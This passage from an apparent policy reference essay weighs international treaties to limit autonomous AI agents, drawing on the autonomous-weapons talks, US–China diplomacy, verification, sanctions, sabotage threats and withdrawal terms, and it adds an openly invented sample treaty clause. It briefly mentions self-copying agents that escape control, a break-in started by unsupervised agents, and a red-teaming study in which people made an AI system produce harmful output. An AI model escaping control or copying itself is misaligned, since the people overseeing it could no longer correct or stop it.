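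The lead also affects who wants to join. The United States would be seven months ahead when it responded to Chinese cheating, so slow detection would harm it less. But if both countries ran agents freely, the leader might expect 7 points a year instead of 3, which is more than it would get from mutual restraint. It would then sign only if it became more worried about its own agents or received something else in return, not because inspections improved.

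### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent more than a decade trying to restrict lethal autonomous weapons, often called killer robots, through talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus.

The negotiators had to define autonomy first. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. A drone ordered to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley would therefore be autonomous, even though someone chose the tanks and the valley. Similarly, under the sample clause, blanket consent in advance doesn't count as approval.

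Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a general duty to maintain such control over the use of force and a ban on weapons that by their nature lack it. It would also ban weapons that pick out people from data such as weight, heat or sound. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. For other targets, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects, such as a bus carrying soldiers, may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

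The draft under discussion in August 2026 prohibited weapons whose effects an attacker could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia and the United States insisted on changes before the experts adopted their report in September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer mentions ethics, design and development, or those four qualities. The two delegations also removed a requirement that, before a strike, a human check targets preselected by AI, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). The report still affirms that human judgement and control are necessary, but governments can now interpret that in many ways.

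On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia (Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). The committee had approved a milder resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The United States neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, so its position seems to have hardened, although the 2023 text asked mainly for a report.

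Three weeks later, the parties to the CCW met in Geneva for their five-yearly review. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final mandate uses weaker language, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. On 21 November the conference gave a group of experts two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

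### Who resisted binding rules, and why

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that humans should have control but wanted each state to decide how. Turkey's delegation told the expert group that the group's text should not become a step towards binding law, and that human control need not be constant or direct, according to another United Nations transcript.

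IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. In Geneva, the American delegation looked for a consensus text, while diplomats accused the Russian delegation of stalling, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relays The Guardian's account. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over when observers could speak, and no other state supported Russia.

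Reports differ on whether two American allies, France and Germany, wanted binding rules. The Guardian reported that both, along with Britain, Japan and South Korea, also preferred a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The two governments may have supported a treaty in principle and then given way in the final bargaining, but neither report establishes that.

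The simplest explanation for why most of these states resisted is that they develop these weapons, expect an advantage from them, and doubt that their rivals would hold back (see the first column of the payoff table). Countries that don't build such weapons give up much less by voting for a ban, so the total of 163 votes, though impressive, is a poor guide to how a treaty would work.

### How a weapon differs from an office agent

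The weapons talks are an imperfect test because a weapon has an obvious critical moment, the attack, and a treaty can require a human decision just before it. The Mine Ban Treaty, for example, prohibits mines that go off when someone comes near them, but not mines that a soldier watches and sets off by remote control. But an AI agent repairing a shop's tax software may take thousands of steps, and it's hard to say in advance which of them should require a human decision.

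Autonomous weapons also have fewer owners than AI agents, mostly armies, and the laws of war already apply to these weapons. No comparable international law covers coding agents, so Russia's argument that existing law is enough would be weaker in talks about agents. But far more businesses could lose from a ban on agents.

Governments might find general agents easier to limit than weapons in one respect. A weapon mostly endangers the enemy, but an agent that escapes or copies itself may first harm the country that built it. Generals who want autonomous drones could therefore still support a ban on self-copying agents in their own networks. Their government would then be closer to the second column of the table and need less reassurance.

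The definition in the draft would miss some of the worst cases even among military systems. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) describes an American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. A Military Times investigation found that the likely cause was a targeting system called Maven, which had used old data that still marked the school as a military compound. Because people took part in the decision, relying on the system's output, a ban on weapons that act without an operator probably would not have applied.

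### Where Washington and Beijing stand

An agreement on agents would achieve little without the US and China, the two countries that lead in AI. After a summit in September, the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The "super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so it covers far more than the superintelligence that campaigners want to ban.

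US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Before the two presidents met again in November, he said he expected both countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help prepare for a treaty, since inspectors from both sides would need to accept the same tests.

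On 20 November Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But neither government included this in a written statement after the talks, as VOA points out. The word "major" could exclude a drone that kills three people or an agent that breaks into a power company. "Involved" could mean that an officer chose the general aim and did not supervise what followed. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken its promise.

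The understanding also does not cover civilian agents. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites a Fox News report. Perhaps he would accept national rules, or a bargain with China alone, but not an international regulator.

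China's position is unclear. In September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and in October it abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that this ambiguity is deliberate. China supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions have matured", which commits it to nothing this year. On broader limits to AI development, Trump's remark is a vague, secondhand account of what Xi wants.

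The United States is tightening its limits on chip sales to China and on Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries. This complicates the most promising idea borrowed from the nuclear treaty, supplying chips only to countries that accept inspections. The United States could offer to relax its restrictions in return for inspections. But Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is already allowed to buy because it is building its own, so the offer may lose its appeal within a few years.

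### A treaty for everyone, for two, or for the willing

A universal treaty would have the most legitimacy and leave companies the fewest countries where they could escape the ban. It would also be slow to negotiate, because under consensus rules one government can hold up all the others, as Russia did in Geneva. Voting would prevent that, but a state that loses a vote can refuse to join.

The record of strict treaties is also discouraging. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and sorted them by how much oversight they provide. Under the strictest agreements, an independent body checks compliance. Under weaker ones, states report on themselves or can only consult each other about their concerns. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two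 in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired.

This short analysis came out of a two-day research event, and a count of new agreements gives only a rough picture. Inspectors went on checking the destruction of chemical weapons until 2023 under a treaty from the 1990s. Still, a drafter who wants inspectors to read companies' approval logs is asking for more intrusive verification than the kinds states have largely stopped agreeing to. Wan and colleagues think that strong verification becomes possible when rivals have a great deal to lose from hidden cheating and no other way to discover it. AI agents may come to meet these conditions if governments start to believe that the danger is real.

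States may be able to get round a blocked forum by negotiating outside it. In 2007 a group of states left the CCW talks and started the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. They agreed on the goal first, gave themselves two years, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Their convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. After an earlier review of the CCW failed, diplomats said that a ban by countries that don't make the weapons would be of little use (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021).

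For AI agents that objection is slightly weaker, because the companies that build them want foreign customers. Fifty countries could ban the sale of covered agents that lack locked approvals and reliable logs. An American company might then adopt the same settings everywhere, since maintaining two versions costs money. But the coalition could not stop it from running unsupervised agents in its own laboratory, which is where the July break-in started.

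A US–China agreement would cover those laboratories. It could be quick by diplomatic standards, because two governments can settle details that 128 cannot, but other countries may resent having to accept terms they did not write. Passing national laws first and aligning them later would be faster still, but the first country to pass one risks the worst outcome in the table, in which it holds back while its rival does not. A legislature can reduce that risk by passing a law that takes effect only when named countries have equivalent laws.

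The most plausible path probably starts with a written US–China agreement that sets the same limits for both countries and lets others join on equal terms. Until then, national laws could cover sales and approvals. No step taken since September amounts to such an agreement, but an incident channel and shared tests would be sensible first parts of one.

### Exempting the armed forces

Armies will ask for an exemption, and many governments will insist on it. But military agents are among the most dangerous, and an army and a bank can use the same model files. If a treaty exempted armies, a company could therefore keep its unsupervised agents by signing a defence contract.

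The Trump–Xi understanding is almost the opposite of a military exemption, because it covers only military decisions and leaves businesses free. A treaty could apply the same supervision rule to everyone and list a few narrow military exceptions. One exception might let an agent defend its own side's networks without waiting for approval. The ICRC's rule for weapons is a helpful model because it allows autonomy where a mistake is least likely to hurt a civilian. An agent that cuts off an infected military computer meets that standard fairly well, but one that attacks a server abroad does not, since the server may belong to a hospital.

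### Rewards and penalties

A penalty makes being caught worse for a state, so it can deter cheating even if inspectors miss many violations. Membership benefits work in a similar way if a state caught cheating could lose them. The next table uses the earlier payoffs for a state that mainly wants an advantage.

| What happens to A if B catches it cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter A |
|---|---|
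| B runs agents too | 57% |
| B runs agents too, and A loses benefits worth 2 points | 44% |
| B runs agents too, and sanctions cost A 3 points | 40% |
| All of these | 33% |

Older treaties offer members trade and knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention requires states to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of materials and information for peaceful purposes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's preamble lists free trade in chemicals as a goal. An AI treaty could offer inspected chips, supervised use of leading models, and warnings about newly discovered attacks. The warnings may be the easiest to deliver because they cost little, and members would miss them if they stopped.

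Sanctions deter only if other states would impose them. Finke thinks a violation might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, but he doubts either would have much force against a great power. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action against themselves or their friends. A referral could therefore help against a country that hosts a secret data centre, but not against the United States or China, the two governments that matter most.

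Finke thinks a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. Reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still needed to trade with those without it, and he is unsure that they would. He also mentions proposals in which governments hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. That would be a much stronger deterrent than a referral, since nobody would have to win a vote. But a government might also withhold its key over an unrelated dispute, such as one about tariffs.

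### Threats of sabotage

States that can't rely on courts or councils may threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that such threats could slow AI development without much cooperation. But they rate the risk of war as high, because sabotage can escalate, and doubt that the arrangement would last. Each country would have to be able to see what its rivals were building and damage it. This may be possible while leading models need many thousands of chips, but better methods could make the projects smaller and harder to find. Security would also have to keep out criminals while letting in foreign spies. Barnett and Scher are not neutral about the alternatives, because they want an internationally agreed halt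 and Scher is the lead author of the draft agreement with the 16-chip rule.

The threat of sabotage seems even less useful for a ban on autonomy. A government could hardly bomb or hack every office with 16 chips, and it would be very hard to tell a supervised agent from an unsupervised one from outside. Sabotage would also conflict with other parts of the treaty. A rule that makes companies secure their model weights also keeps out rivals' spies, and attacks on declared data centres would make governments less willing to admit inspectors, as in Iran. An unused threat may encourage states to sign, but carrying it out could destroy the inspections that compliance depends on.

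### When to relax the limits

States may accept a ban more readily if they know how it could end. In a paper he presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke considers an agreement to limit training compute, which states would relax by raising the limit in steps. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's AI.

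He judges possible conditions for doing so by four standards. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition reflects the real danger even when companies try to game it. The second is sovereignty, which requires a way out for a state that changes its mind. The third is ease of verification, and the fourth is precedent.

None of the conditions does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with the danger, and developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI incidents might reassure people, but someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident on purpose. A lack of incidents under a ban also does not prove that lifting it would be safe. A council of experts could decide, but it might weigh extinction against unemployment differently from the governments that appointed it.

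Technical tests can miss weaknesses, though they are tempting because they look objective. Finke describes a test by Zou and colleagues, who paid people to make an AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relaxed its limit based on the first result would have done so too early.

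Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

It's sensible to postpone a decision that nobody can yet make well. But if the limit expires when the parties can't agree on what follows, a government that wants to be free of it can refuse every proposal and wait. This risk and the temptation to cheat as the end approaches are good reasons to keep the limit in force until a large majority votes to change it. Finke suggests a related solution, in which a chosen group of signatories can approve the next phase without the rest.

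He also thinks that restrictions on dangerous abilities, such as self-copying, might not need relaxing if someone could define them well enough. The sample clause is partly a restriction of this kind, but states might still find good reasons to raise its eight-hour limit.

### How to leave

Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a site so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could begin training. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

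Four months' notice is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in one study. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a state had to wait three years before giving a year's notice, and the United States has given notice twice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires a year's notice, and a party that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the fighting stops. The wartime rule would suit an AI treaty, since a government would most want to turn off approvals during a war. But no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, and strict exit terms are easiest to accept for countries that have little to give up.

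A short notice period also hurts the members who stay. If China left, the United States would have four months to respond, which is about how long AI agents' time horizons have recently taken to double. Finke's reasoning is based on how long it takes to build a data centre, but a state that already has the chips and weights can start running unsupervised agents on the day it leaves, or even earlier, as North Korea's disputed exit from the nuclear treaty suggests. Notice is useful for a ban on training, but a ban on running agents also needs rules about which chips and weights a departing state may keep.

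These paragraphs, again an invention for this reference, would complete the sample clause:

> (11) This treaty takes effect when the United States and China have both ratified it. (12) It applies to armed forces, but a military agent may act without approval to defend its own side's networks if it cannot copy itself or act outside those networks. (13) When the inspectorate confirms a serious breach, other parties shall stop supplying the offender with AI chips and access to covered agents until it corrects the breach. No party may veto a finding about itself. (14) The limit on covered agents continues until two thirds of the parties vote to raise it, based on published evidence of safety. (15) A party may withdraw with a year's notice, or four months' notice if a state outside the treaty is about to train or run covered agents on a large scale. Chips and weights that a party received under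 the treaty remain subject to inspection after it withdraws.

Under paragraph 11, neither of the two leading countries has to hold back alone, but either can block the treaty. Paragraph 13 would hurt most countries badly. Its effect on the United States would depend heavily on the Dutch toolmaker ASML and on TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan. Taiwan could not easily join the treaty, because China does not recognise it as a state. The drafters would need a separate arrangement for the factories, which China and the United States would both want to write.

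If the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving the ban, the shop's programmer would still have to approve her coding agent's important steps during that year. The American and Chinese governments could both use the time to prepare for unsupervised agents.
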